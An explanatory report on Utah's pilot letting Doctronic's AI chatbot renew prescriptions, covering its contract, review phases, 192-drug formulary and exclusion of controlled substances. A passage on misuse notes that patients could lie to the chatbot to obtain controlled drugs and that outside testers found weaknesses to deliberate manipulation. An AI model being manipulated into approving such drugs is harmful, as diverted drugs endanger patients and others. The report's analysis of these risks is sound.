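# Which drugs Utah's Doctronic pilot lets AI renew, and which it excludes

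## The pilot and the role of its drug list

Doctronic is a New York company that runs an AI chatbot people ask about their symptoms and medicines. In December 2025 it began a pilot in Utah in which the chatbot can renew prescriptions for state residents. According to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), no AI system in the country had been allowed to do this before. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs, and patients have to go to a human clinician to renew any others.

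The pilot's terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a contract that all three parties signed despite the word "draft" in its title. The office (the AI Office for short) supervises the pilot with the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses Utah's doctors. Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the contract, justifies the pilot by the shortage of primary care physicians, which affects at least part of all but five Utah counties. Doctronic argued that an AI could handle routine renewals for doctors and keep patients from running out of medicine while they wait for an appointment.

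### Renewals, refills and new prescriptions

When a clinician first prescribes a drug, they choose the dose and often authorize a number of refills, which the pharmacy can dispense without further approval. Once the refills run out or the prescription expires, the pharmacy needs a new authorization, even if the patient has taken the same drug for years. If the drug and dose stay the same, this authorization is called a renewal. Renewal is the only one of these steps the AI may take, and each renewal lasts 30, 60 or 90 days.

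Doctronic also agreed to cap the number of renewals for each drug and to require an in-person or video visit with a clinician after a limited number of renewals. The contract gives no figure for either limit.

News reports usually call the AI's task a refill, as do many of the state's own pages, but the word makes the job sound more clerical than it is. A pharmacist who dispenses an authorized refill carries out someone else's decision, whereas whoever renews a prescription decides that the patient should stay on the drug. People disagree about how much judgment this takes in practice. In its proposal, Doctronic says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient, or after asking a standard set of questions. But Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, said in remarks to the Associated Press that appear in Nonalgorithmic's *Who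 renews your prescription?* (2026) that many patients' medical history or situation turns out to have changed after six months.

Renewals matter most for maintenance medications, which people take continuously for a lasting condition such as high blood pressure, not briefly for an infection or injury. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes Doctronic's pilot as strictly limited to maintenance refills of stable, existing prescriptions.

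### The mitigation agreement

Utah lets only licensed professionals prescribe. Software has no license, so a company whose AI authorized renewals would ordinarily be breaking the law. The state allows the pilot through a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract in which it promises not to enforce certain rules against one company, for one described task, during a supervised trial. The AI Office negotiates these contracts under a 2024 state law, but the head of the agency that regulates the field must also sign. Zachary Boyd, the AI Office's director, and Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's chief executive, signed on October 23, 2025. Mark Steinagel, who directs the Division of Professional Licensing, completed the contract by signing on October 24.

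The Division gave up several kinds of enforcement:

- It will not treat the AI's renewals as "unlawful conduct", the part of Utah's licensing law that covers practicing without a license.
- It relaxes the rules for telehealth providers. The AI's scripted questioning counts as taking the patient's history, and Doctronic does not have to keep a medical record for each patient and make it available.
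- It will not discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, provided that the physician has no direct dealings with the patient or with another provider.

Federal law and privacy law still apply in full, and a patient whom a bad renewal harms can still sue.

In return, Doctronic took on several duties. The most relevant here, in section 16, is that it may not use its AI to renew any medication missing from the formulary in Schedule C. This formulary is the list of drugs the AI may renew, unlike a hospital's or insurance plan's formulary, which lists the drugs it stocks or pays for. The Division's promise holds only as long as Doctronic keeps to the terms, so renewing an unlisted drug would fall outside the legal protection. The AI Office can also end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

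Schedule C therefore lists the permitted drugs, and the AI cannot renew any others. The contract has no matching list of banned drugs. Listing permitted drugs is more cautious than listing banned ones, because the AI still cannot renew a dangerous drug that the drafters forgot or a new one that comes to market later.

The drawback is that, outside three named categories, readers have to infer why a drug is missing from the formulary. Doctronic proposed the list and aimed it at the most commonly prescribed medications in Utah, so a drug may be missing because it is dangerous or simply because few people take it. The contract explicitly excludes only controlled substances, which the law restricts because people can misuse them or become dependent on them. The *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary*, Doctronic's public version of the list, also excludes injectables and medications for attention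 deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

### How the AI handles a request

A patient opens a free account on a Doctronic website, confirms that they live in Utah and picks a drug from the list. The service costs $4, according to Nonalgorithmic. Before the conversation goes further, Doctronic has to tell the patient that they are dealing with generative AI, how the company will use their data, and how to complain to the state.

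An outside identity service then confirms who the patient is (the proposal mentions CLEAR and ID.me as likely partners), partly to stop one person from collecting several renewals through several accounts. Next the patient uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old prescription label. Image-recognition software reads the drug, the dose and the patient's name, and compares the name with the verified identity. If the software cannot read the label or the names do not match, the request stops and the patient gets an email address for technical support.

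After the label is confirmed, Doctronic checks the patient's dispensing record through Surescripts, a national network for prescription and pharmacy data, in case the photograph is out of date. If the record shows a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule, a clinician licensed in Utah takes over the case.

Only then does the AI ask its medical questions, which fall under eight headings:

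1. the exact drug, dose, frequency and route (by mouth, for example);
2. the condition it treats;
3. whether it is working;
4. side effects;
5. other medicines and supplements that could interact with it;
6. recent changes in the patient's health, including whether they have had the laboratory tests that the drug calls for;
7. allergies;
8. symptoms related to the drug or the condition.

The AI compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or escalates the case to a licensed physician. It must escalate when the case falls outside the guidelines, when pieces of information conflict, or when the patient's condition suggests the drug may be causing problems. A patient can ask for a human at any point. An approved renewal goes to the patient's pharmacy with a label showing it came from an AI system, and a pharmacist who has doubts can refer it to a Doctronic physician.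 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) outlined the same sequence in July, so the working service seems to follow the plan fairly closely.

Most of what the AI learns during a renewal comes from the patient. The dispensing record lists the drugs pharmacies have dispensed, but contains no test results, diagnoses or doctor's notes. The AI therefore relies on the patient's memory when it asks about laboratory tests under the sixth heading.

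In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (the AI Office) considered whether the pilot should depend on access to the patient's electronic health record. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists four considerations that reduce the risk of working without the record, and the first is the design of the formulary. If the list holds only drugs for which a mistaken renewal does little damage, the AI can know less about the patient and still be acceptably safe. According to its FAQ, the office is generally more reluctant to test a use of AI when a mistake could cause more serious or lasting damage.

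### The three phases of physician review

The contract loosens human supervision in stages:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | A monthly sample of 5 to 10% of renewals, afterwards |

In Phase Three, Doctronic must also analyze escalated cases every quarter and review the whole system once a year. Throughout, it has to measure how often the AI approves requests and how often physicians agree with it. The contract calls these measures benchmarks but sets no pass mark for them, so the AI Office has a good deal of discretion to decide when the results are good enough to move on.

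Later accounts give a different number for the first phase. Nonalgorithmic, for instance, reports that physicians check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines, which could be many times more than 250 patients overall. Both versions are right for different dates, because the state changed the rule after signing, according to the AI Office's FAQ. The pilot was originally to advance once pharmacies had filled 250 prescriptions in total (the FAQ counts prescriptions where the contract counts patients). Now each medication group advances to Phase Two separately, after 250 filled prescriptions and still with the office's approval. The FAQ does not date the change or mention the threshold of 1,000 for Phase Two, so it is unclear whether that number also applies group by group.

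Under the original rule, the AI could have begun renewing antidepressants and blood thinners without a physician checking first, even if nearly all of the first 250 patients had wanted blood pressure tablets. Under the amendment, the AI's record with one group of drugs doesn't count toward ending that check for another. Schedule C sorts its drugs into nine classes. If those are the groups the state means, physicians will have to check at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list leaves Phase One, and the classes patients request least will stay under full review the longest.

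### Where the pilot stands in December 2026

The public first heard of the pilot in January 2026, some weeks after it began. Fortune (2026) reported that an AI was prescribing with "no doctor required", but that described the later phases. About three months after launch, the pilot was still in Phase One and a licensed practitioner had to authorize every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. On April 20 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), an advisory body of clinicians, asked the state to suspend the pilot, but the state did not. In July physicians were still reviewing every order, Perrone reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), though Doctronic expected to switch to fully automated renewals soon.

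It is unclear whether any group of drugs has made that switch since then. Nonalgorithmic, citing the Utah public radio station KUER, reports Doctronic data showing that the AI completed fewer than 600 requests from January through September. If only those requests count toward the threshold of 250, at most two groups could have reached it by the end of September, and reaching it does not by itself move a group to the next phase. Phase One rules probably still apply to most of the list, and perhaps all of it.

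It is also unclear whether the pilot's contract is still in force. The contract ran for 12 months from the last signature, so its first term ended on October 24, 2026. Doctronic could request one extension of up to 12 months, at least 30 days before the end of the term, although the AI Office's FAQ refers to up to two extensions. The FAQ also lists October 2026 as the end of the pilot's term and says that continuation is not automatic and is for the office to decide. Yet Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), published on December 1, describes the pilot in the present tense as running under a mitigation agreement. The state most likely granted an extension, but this is unconfirmed.

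Utah approved three more health AI pilots in October (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, 2026). On November 24 the state's AI Office posted a draft law on clinical AI, which has no bill number yet. According to Nonalgorithmic, the draft would require a mitigation agreement for any system that acts before a clinician has meaningfully reviewed its output. Checking only a sample of outputs, or checking them after they reach the patient, would not count as meaningful review. By that standard only Phase One of Doctronic's pilot has meaningful review, so the company could run the two later phases only as long as the state kept renewing its mitigation agreement.

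## The drugs the AI may renew

The formulary is Schedule C of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Doctronic, a plain alphabetical table that runs from acetaminophen to vitamin E. It has 192 numbered entries. Each gives a drug's generic name (or several names, for products that combine drugs), one or two diagnoses, and one of nine classes. Sorted by class, the list looks like this:

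| Class | Entries | Typical drugs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inflammation and pain | 50 | Ibuprofen, prednisone, cetirizine (allergies), albuterol (asthma) |
| Cardiovascular | 42 | Lisinopril and amlodipine (blood pressure), atorvastatin (cholesterol) |
| Digestion and nutrition | 32 | Omeprazole (acid reflux), docusate (constipation), vitamin D |
| Mental and brain health | 21 | Sertraline (depression and anxiety), donepezil (dementia), rizatriptan (migraine) |
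| Women's health | 15 | Birth control, estradiol (menopause), oxybutynin (overactive bladder) |
| Metabolic | 12 | Metformin (diabetes), levothyroxine (underactive thyroid), allopurinol (gout) |
| Eye | 8 | Latanoprost (glaucoma), olopatadine (eye allergies) |
| Men's health | 7 | Tamsulosin (enlarged prostate), sildenafil (erectile dysfunction) |
| Blood thinners | 5 | Apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel, ticagrelor, aspirin |
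| Total | 192 | |

Painkillers are the largest class on the list, which includes acetaminophen and nine anti-inflammatory drugs, among them ibuprofen, naproxen and celecoxib. Fortune was therefore wrong when it reported in January that the list leaves out drugs for pain management. HLTH (2026), a health-industry news and events company, was closer when it wrote that the pilot excludes narcotics.

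The classes are also loosely defined. The "inflammation and pain" class includes eight inhaled medicines for asthma and chronic lung disease, along with steroid tablets, muscle relaxants and a mouthwash for gum disease. The bladder drugs are listed under "women's health", although men take them too.

These classes may also be the groups that leave Phase One separately. If so, 250 renewals of allergy tablets and ibuprofen could count toward ending advance review of prednisone and asthma inhalers. Doctronic's public version of the list has 14 categories instead of nine, and it separates allergy, respiratory and pain drugs. If those categories are the groups, the whole list would need at least 3,500 filled prescriptions to leave Phase One, not 2,250. The state has not published which grouping it uses. Its AI Office could also keep a group in Phase One if the group's 250 prescriptions came from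 only a few of its drugs.

### Blood pressure drugs

High blood pressure is the most frequent diagnosis in Schedule C. It appears beside 30 of the 42 cardiovascular drugs, and beside two more (doxazosin and terazosin) under men's health, because they also treat an enlarged prostate. Most of these drugs are tablets that people take every day for years. They work in several ways:

- ACE inhibitors (benazepril, enalapril, lisinopril and ramipril) reduce the body's production of angiotensin II, a hormone that narrows blood vessels.
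- Angiotensin receptor blockers (irbesartan, losartan, olmesartan, telmisartan and valsartan) leave the hormone in place but stop it from acting on the vessels.
- Beta blockers (atenolol, bisoprolol, carvedilol, labetalol, metoprolol, nebivolol and propranolol) slow the heart and make it beat less forcefully.
- Calcium channel blockers (amlodipine, diltiazem, nifedipine and verapamil) relax the muscle in artery walls. Diltiazem and verapamil slow the heart as well.
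- Diuretics (chlorthalidone, furosemide, hydrochlorothiazide, spironolactone and torsemide) make the kidneys pass more salt and water, which leaves less fluid in the bloodstream.
- Hydralazine relaxes the arteries directly.

The remaining four entries combine two drugs in one pill, such as lisinopril with hydrochlorothiazide.

Doctronic probably wanted this group because many people take these drugs, the prescriptions seldom end, and a patient who runs out may feel fine while their blood pressure climbs. But the lack of symptoms also makes the AI's job harder, because it asks whether the drug is working and patients can't tell from how they feel. They need a recent reading from a clinic or a home cuff. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's May memorandum acknowledges that a series of readings in a health record can reveal that treatment has pushed blood pressure or heart rate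 too low, but the dispensing record contains no such readings.

Of the other 12 cardiovascular drugs, nine lower cholesterol or other blood fats. Five of those are statins, which reduce the amount of cholesterol the liver makes. The last three are nitroglycerin for chest pain, a combination of sacubitril and valsartan for heart failure, and flecainide for abnormal heart rhythms. The state has since taken flecainide off the list.

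### Diabetes drugs

Eight entries treat diabetes, and patients take all of them by mouth:

- Metformin, usually the first drug a doctor tries, reduces the sugar that the liver releases into the blood.
- Glimepiride and glipizide make the pancreas release more insulin, the hormone that moves sugar out of the blood. They do so even when blood sugar is already normal, so they can push it too low.
- Linagliptin and sitagliptin prolong the effect of gut hormones that trigger insulin after a meal.
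- Dapagliflozin and empagliflozin make the kidneys pass sugar into the urine.
- Pioglitazone makes the body's tissues respond better to insulin.

Schedule C lists the diagnosis as "diabetes", but these drugs are for type 2, the common form, in which the body still makes some insulin. People with type 1 make little or none and have to take insulin, usually by injection. Insulin isn't on the list, so the pilot offers them almost nothing. A person with type 2 who takes both metformin and insulin could renew the metformin through Doctronic but would need a clinician for the insulin.

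The rest of the metabolic class consists of two thyroid hormone products, allopurinol for gout and alendronate for weak bones.

### Birth control

Ten of the 15 women's health entries list contraception. Eight of them combine ethinyl estradiol, a synthetic estrogen, with a second hormone called a progestin. Together they stop the ovaries from releasing an egg. The progestin also thickens the mucus at the neck of the womb, which makes it harder for sperm to get through.

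These eight contraceptives differ mainly in the progestin and in how the hormones enter the body. The one with etonogestrel is a flexible vaginal ring, typically worn for three weeks at a time, and the one with norelgestromin is a skin patch changed weekly. For the other six, Doctronic gives brand names of daily pills, such as Yaz and Ortho Tri-Cyclen.

The two entries without estrogen are norethindrone and medroxyprogesterone. Doctors often choose progestin-only contraception for women who should avoid estrogen, which can raise the risk of blood clots. Norethindrone is known as the "mini-pill". Medroxyprogesterone is an odd inclusion, because its contraceptive form is an injection and Doctronic says it excludes injectables.

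A patient who runs out of these contraceptives can become pregnant if renewal is delayed by even a week or two. The other five entries in the class are estradiol and progesterone, used mostly for menopause, and three drugs for an overactive bladder.

### Drugs sold without a prescription

A good part of the list is on the open shelves of any pharmacy. A little over 40 of the 192 entries, more than a fifth, have a version that people in the United States can buy without a prescription for a complaint that Schedule C lists. Most are of the following kinds:

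| Kind | Entries | Drugs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vitamins, minerals and other supplements | 14 | Vitamins B2, B12, C and E; two forms of vitamin D; niacin; folic acid; calcium, alone and with vitamin D; iron; magnesium; melatonin; *Lactobacillus* |
| Allergy medicines | 11 | Cetirizine, diphenhydramine, fexofenadine, levocetirizine and loratadine tablets; azelastine, fluticasone, mometasone and triamcinolone nasal sprays; ketotifen and olopatadine eye drops |
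| Painkillers | 7 | Acetaminophen, aspirin, ibuprofen, naproxen, diclofenac gel, lidocaine patches, phenazopyridine (urinary pain) |
| Laxatives and diarrhea remedies | 4 | Bisacodyl, docusate, senna with docusate, loperamide |
| Heartburn medicines | 3 | Esomeprazole, famotidine, omeprazole |

A handful of others have a nonprescription version too, such as hydrocortisone cream and meclizine for motion sickness.

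Doctors do prescribe these products. Some insurance plans pay for a nonprescription drug only if a doctor prescribes it, and several of the drugs also come in stronger versions that require a prescription. For instance, pharmacies sell 200 mg ibuprofen tablets without a prescription, but 800 mg tablets require one. An AI renewal could therefore save some patients money or a trip to the doctor.

Still, the pilot expands access less than the total number of entries suggests. About 150 entries are available only by prescription. For most of the others, a patient who runs out can buy more without a prescription the same day, perhaps at a lower strength or a higher price. Nonprescription versions are most common in digestion and nutrition, where 20 of the 32 entries have one.

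### Generic names without doses

Schedule C lists drugs by generic name and gives no doses. Only one entry, "lidocaine patch", includes the route, meaning how the drug enters the body. Sometimes the class or diagnosis makes the route clear. Timolol is listed under eye drugs, so the entry must mean the drops for glaucoma and not the tablets for blood pressure. The route is harder to determine for budesonide. Its diagnoses are "inflammatory disease" and "auto-immune", and Doctronic's version gives two brand names, Entocort, a capsule for bowel disease, and Pulmicort, an inhaled medicine for asthma.

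Schedule C doesn't list doses, so it sets no maximum, and one name can cover quite different treatments. The AI still can't choose a dose, because a renewal never changes it. The entry for norethindrone, for example, could plausibly mean the contraceptive pill, which contains 0.35 mg, or Aygestin, the brand name given on Doctronic's page. Aygestin is a 5 mg tablet of a closely related form, norethindrone acetate, which doctors prescribe for endometriosis and missed periods, not as birth control.

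The entry for a laxative is similarly confusing. Schedule C lists "polyethylene glycol 3350 with electrolytes", the name of a prescription drink that empties the bowel before a colonoscopy. Doctronic's page repeats the name but gives the brand as MiraLAX, an over-the-counter laxative that contains no electrolytes. The listed diagnosis is constipation, so the drafters probably meant MiraLAX.

The list omits some combination pills even though it includes their ingredients. Valsartan and hydrochlorothiazide each have an entry, but the tablet that combines them does not. The same is true of sitagliptin and metformin. On a literal reading of the contract, the AI could renew either pair of drugs only if the patient takes them as separate pills.

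It is less clear whether the diagnoses in Schedule C limit what the AI may do. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter answering the Medical Board's request to suspend the pilot, says that the AI renews prescriptions only for "specific chronic conditions". The contract has no separate list of conditions, and its ban covers only unlisted medications. Spironolactone, for example, is listed for heart failure and high blood pressure, but dermatologists often prescribe it for acne. The contract doesn't say whether the AI should refuse to renew it for acne, though the AI could still send the case to a physician if its clinical guidelines don't cover that use.

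### Why the published totals differ

Almost no public account of the pilot uses the contract's figure of 192 drugs. Fortune reported 190 in January, and HLTH reported 191 the same month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* still gave 191 about seven months after the pilot began, while Doctronic's *Prescription refills* page said 190 in August. The AI Office's May memorandum says "approximately 190", which is consistent with the contract.

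Three entries explain the differences: the lidocaine patch, flecainide, and a headache pill that combines acetaminophen, caffeine and the sedative butalbital.

| Version of the list | Butalbital pill | Flecainide | Lidocaine patch | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contract as signed, October 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 192 |
| Company's page, March 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | 191 |
| Company's page, June 2026 | No | Yes | No | 190 |
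| Contract after the state's removals | No | No | Yes | 190 |

In March, Doctronic's page gave a total of 190 medications, but the table below it listed 191. The 191 in news reports is therefore probably a count of the company's list, and 190 may have started as a round number. By June, the butalbital pill was no longer on the page, and the table matched the stated total.

Doctronic has not said why it left out the lidocaine patch, and the omission may be a mistake. The contract allows the company to renew listed drugs but doesn't require it to, so leaving one out doesn't break any rule.

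The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's FAQ confirms that butalbital and flecainide have come off the formulary since the pilot began. Subtracting them from the contract's list leaves 190 drugs, the same total as on the company's page, but only 189 drugs are on both lists. The state's reduced list includes the lidocaine patch, while the company's June list has flecainide instead.

The FAQ gives no dates for the removals. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Board, mentions only one removed drug and doesn't name it, so the state may have removed the two drugs at different times. The AI Office proposed removing flecainide on May 6. The June page may have been out of date, or the removal may not yet have taken effect. Nothing public shows that the AI renewed flecainide after the state withdrew permission. But patients choose their drug from Doctronic's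 list, so listing a drug the state has removed is worse than leaving out the lidocaine patch.

### How Doctronic and the state made the list

Doctronic wrote the first draft of the formulary. In its proposal, the company promised to recommend a formulary to the state and said the pilot would focus on drugs with low potential for abuse and established safety profiles for routine renewal. The name of the file attached to the contract includes the date September 25, 2025, about four weeks before the parties signed it.

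According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's memorandum, several other clinicians, all Utah-licensed physicians or pharmacists, then reviewed the company's formulary in coordination with the Division of Professional Licensing. They recommended removing "several additional medications" that they considered riskier, and Doctronic removed them before launch.

The memorandum does not name the drugs the reviewers removed. Comparing the signed contract with the company's later list doesn't identify them, because only the lidocaine patch disappeared between October and March. The reviewers must therefore have removed the drugs before the signing, from a draft that is not public. The names would show what the reviewers considered unacceptable. They evidently accepted flecainide and the butalbital pill, both of which the state later removed.

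Accounts of the reviewers' role also vary. According to Doctronic's formulary page, the company's clinical team developed the list "in partnership with" pharmacists and doctors from Utah. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* (2026) instead reports that the team developed the list and "independent pharmacists" reviewed it, with no mention of outside doctors. The AI Office's account is the most detailed and includes both professions and a state agency. These accounts could all be true, but people who helped write the list would not be independent reviewers of it. None of the accounts gives the reviewers' names or number, or the test they used to decide that a drug was too risky.

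The review also covered the rest of the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce wrote in April that the review had produced a large number of suggested changes and safeguards, "many of which" the state and the company adopted. This implies that they turned some down, but the AI Office's memorandum suggests that Doctronic accepted all the recommended drug removals.

The Medical Board seems to have had no part in this. Fierce Healthcare reported that the Board said it learned of the partnership only once the system was live. The state has since set up a more formal process. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's FAQ, a proposal for a clinical pilot now goes to independent clinicians and an advisory network, then to a working group of the Medical Board, and the company revises its formulary in response. The Board set up that working group in 2026, so Doctronic's original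 list cannot have gone through it.

Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company had been "very conservative" with the first formulary and hopes to add drugs once the system has proved safe. The exclusion of all injectables supports that description, but the length of the list does not. According to the FAQ, the formularies in Utah's refill pilots, which also include ones run by Legion Health and August AI, range from roughly 20 drugs to roughly 200. Doctronic's was the first and is at or near the top of that range.

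## Controlled substances and the risk of misuse

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Doctronic excludes controlled substances because people can misuse them or become dependent on them. The contract excludes no other group of drugs by name. In April 2026 the Utah Department of Commerce assured the Medical Board that the AI may not handle controlled substances.

### What counts as a controlled substance

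The federal Controlled Substances Act sorts controlled substances into five schedules. Schedule I is for drugs with no accepted medical use, such as heroin. The other four contain medicines, roughly in descending order of risk. Utah has its own five schedules, with similar criteria. Under Utah Code's *Controlled Substances Advisory Committee Act*, a drug belongs in Schedule II if it has an accepted medical use but also a high potential for abuse that may lead to severe dependence. Schedule III is for drugs with less potential for abuse.

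Utah Code's *Utah Controlled Substances Act* defines a drug as controlled if it appears in either the state or federal schedules. Doctronic's contract doesn't define the term, so this definition presumably applies. The choice of definition matters for a few common drugs that only one of the two governments controls.

For the main groups, the two sets of schedules agree. These are the placements in Utah Code's *Schedules of controlled substances* (2025):

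| Group | Examples | Schedule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opioid painkillers | Hydrocodone, oxycodone, morphine | II |
| Weaker opioid painkillers | Tramadol | IV |
| Stimulants for ADHD | Amphetamine, methylphenidate | II |
| Anabolic steroids | Testosterone | III |
| Benzodiazepines (anxiety, panic attacks, seizures) | Alprazolam, clonazepam, diazepam, lorazepam | IV |
| Sleeping pills | Zolpidem, zaleplon | IV |
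| Appetite suppressants | Phentermine | IV |

The pilot excludes controlled substances in every schedule, so moving a drug to a lower one doesn't make it eligible. In August 2026, for example, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA, 2026), which enforces the federal schedules, proposed moving three newer sleeping pills from Schedule IV to Schedule V, but the AI couldn't renew them under either schedule.

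Patients with the same conditions can often renew other drugs. The formulary has four drugs for insomnia (diphenhydramine, doxepin, hydroxyzine and melatonin) and many for anxiety. But a patient who takes sertraline every day and alprazolam for panic attacks could renew only the sertraline through Doctronic.

### Why the pilot excludes them

Some people with no medical need for controlled drugs are willing to pay for them. They take opioids or benzodiazepines for pleasure, or stimulants to stay awake. Doctors call the movement of prescribed drugs to people without a prescription "diversion." Lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, has no comparable black market, so if the AI renews it wrongly, only the patient is at risk. A wrongly renewed oxycodone prescription can also harm anyone who buys or steals the pills.

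Some patients would therefore have a reason to lie to the AI. Axios reported that critics fear people with an addiction could manipulate the system into approving drugs that a human doctor would probably refuse. The identity check and the dispensing record should stop the crudest attempts, such as inventing a prescription or asking for the next supply weeks early, but they are much less useful when the prescription is real. A patient who has become dependent on a painkiller, or who sells half of every bottle, can have a genuine label and a regular pharmacy history, and only has to tell the chatbot that the pain continues and the drug is helping. Outside testers found potential weaknesses to deliberate manipulation, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reports that hard stops prevent unauthorized dispensing of controlled substances.

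A doctor may notice that a patient is sedated or in withdrawal and can order a urine test, which gives them evidence of misuse that the AI doesn't have. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's May memorandum lists suspected diversion among the concerns that a clinician may have recorded in a patient's health record but that a dispensing record doesn't reliably show. According to the State of Utah's *Controlled Substances Laws and Rules*, the state's licensing division also runs a Controlled Substance Database, which is open only to authorized users. Doctronic's contract requires a Surescripts check but doesn't mention this database.

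Utah also requires a separate license to prescribe controlled drugs. The 2020 text of the law on Justia requires the division to consider whether an applicant has kept effective controls against diversion. The mitigation agreement doesn't give the AI this license.

Federal law would prevent Utah from including these drugs even if it wanted to, because the mitigation agreement can't waive federal law. The most important federal law here is the Ryan Haight Act of 2008, which Congress passed to stop websites from selling controlled drugs to people whom no doctor had examined. According to the DEA's summary in the Federal Register (2022), the act requires that a practitioner issue the prescription for a legitimate medical purpose in the usual course of practice, and that the practitioner have examined the patient in person at least once or be covering for a colleague. A pharmacy that knowingly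 fills a prescription that doesn't meet these conditions also breaks the law.

The act has exceptions for telemedicine, which the DEA has temporarily widened since the Covid-19 pandemic. But these exceptions still require a practitioner to issue the prescription, so they don't cover software prescribing on its own. In Phase One, a physician approves each renewal, so a version of the pilot could conceivably meet the federal conditions. In the later phases, the prescription reaches the pharmacy before any physician has looked at it, which seems incompatible with those conditions.

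This exclusion therefore has a stronger legal basis than the contract alone. The AI Office's director can approve changes to Doctronic's proposal in writing after consulting the Division of Professional Licensing. The state could therefore drop its own ban on controlled substances fairly easily, but Doctronic would still have to comply with the federal ban.

Utah already applies the same restriction to pharmacists. According to the AI Office's memorandum, a pharmacist can dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, but only if the drug is not controlled. Like the AI, the pharmacist may have little more than a dispensing history to rely on, but may also know the patient.

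The exclusion leaves out some patients whom faster renewals might help more than almost anyone taking a drug on the formulary. Federal law forbids refills of Schedule II drugs, so patients who take a stimulant for ADHD need a new prescription every time. Someone who takes a benzodiazepine every day can have seizures if they suddenly run out. But the AI would have to distinguish these patients from those who are misusing the same drugs, and it would have to rely mostly on what patients tell it.

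### The reports about "painkillers" and "ADHD drugs"

Much of the early news coverage described the exclusions inaccurately. Axios reported that the pilot excludes "painkillers, injectables and ADHD drugs". *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, gave nearly the same list, with "pain management drugs" instead of "painkillers", and cited Politico. Similar wording elsewhere probably comes from the same Politico article.

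The claim about painkillers is wrong because the formulary includes ibuprofen, celecoxib and other anti-inflammatory drugs, including ketorolac, a strong one that doctors often use after surgery. It also includes four muscle relaxants (baclofen, cyclobenzaprine, methocarbamol and tizanidine), two migraine drugs, and two antidepressants, duloxetine and nortriptyline, whose listed uses include nerve pain. The painkillers the rule excludes are opioids. Anti-inflammatory drugs can cause serious bleeding, but that risk is separate from misuse.

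Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* was more accurate, because it limited the exclusion to "commonly abused" drugs for pain and ADHD. Medical Economics (2026) correctly described the formulary as noncontrolled, but listed pain medications as a separate exclusion from controlled substances. A patient with arthritis reading this could easily conclude that Doctronic can't renew their celecoxib.

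The claim about ADHD drugs is right that the pilot excludes them, since Schedule C doesn't list ADHD as a diagnosis for any drug. The ban on controlled substances excludes the stimulants, and it would also exclude centanafadine, a new ADHD drug that the DEA placed in Schedule III on October 30, 2026. But the ban doesn't explain why atomoxetine, viloxazine, guanfacine and clonidine are missing. Doctors also prescribe these drugs for ADHD, but none of them is a stimulant or a controlled substance under federal or Utah law.

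Doctronic may have decided to avoid ADHD drugs altogether. Its public formulary page has listed ADHD medications as an excluded category, and Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) also listed them separately from controlled substances in March. But another version of Doctronic's page gives only "narcotics, stimulants" as examples of controlled substances and doesn't exclude ADHD drugs as a group. The legal reason for excluding amphetamine can't explain why atomoxetine is left out.

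Bupropion is on the list for depression and quitting smoking, but some doctors also prescribe it for ADHD, which raises the same question as prescribing spironolactone for acne.

### Hard cases

The rule is easy to apply to oxycodone or ibuprofen. It is harder to apply to drugs that federal and Utah law treat differently, or that closely resemble a controlled drug:

| Drug | Federal status | Utah status | On the signed formulary? |
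| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Butalbital with acetaminophen and caffeine | Exempt | Probably Schedule III | Yes, until the state removed it |
| Carisoprodol | Schedule IV | Schedule IV | No |
| Cyclobenzaprine | Not controlled | Not controlled | Yes |
| Gabapentin | Not controlled | Schedule V | No |
| Pregabalin | Schedule V | Controlled, through the federal schedules | No |

The Utah entries follow the 2025 text of the state's schedules, which the state renumbered in May 2026.

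#### Butalbital

Butalbital, a barbiturate (an older type of sedative), is a Schedule III drug on its own. The headache pill on the signed formulary, best known as Fioricet, combines it with acetaminophen and caffeine. Federal law exempts this combination from the usual controls, and Fioricet appears by name in the Drug Enforcement Administration's *Table of Exempted Prescription Products* (2025).

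The exemption is based on a theory from 1967, when a panel of physicians and federal medical officers reasoned that people would not abuse a barbiturate if each pill also contained enough of a second drug to make them ill first. Under the panel's formula, given in the Drug Enforcement Administration's *Schedules of Controlled Substances Removal of Exemption Status for Inactive Butalbital Products* (2026), the pill must contain at least 70 mg of acetaminophen or 188 mg of aspirin for every 15 mg of barbiturate.

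Fioricet and its sister product Fiorinal both contain 50 mg of the sedative butalbital. With that dose, a pill needs about 233 mg of acetaminophen or about 627 mg of aspirin to qualify for exemption from Schedule III. Fioricet qualifies with 300 mg of acetaminophen, but Fiorinal has only 325 mg of aspirin and remains in Schedule III.

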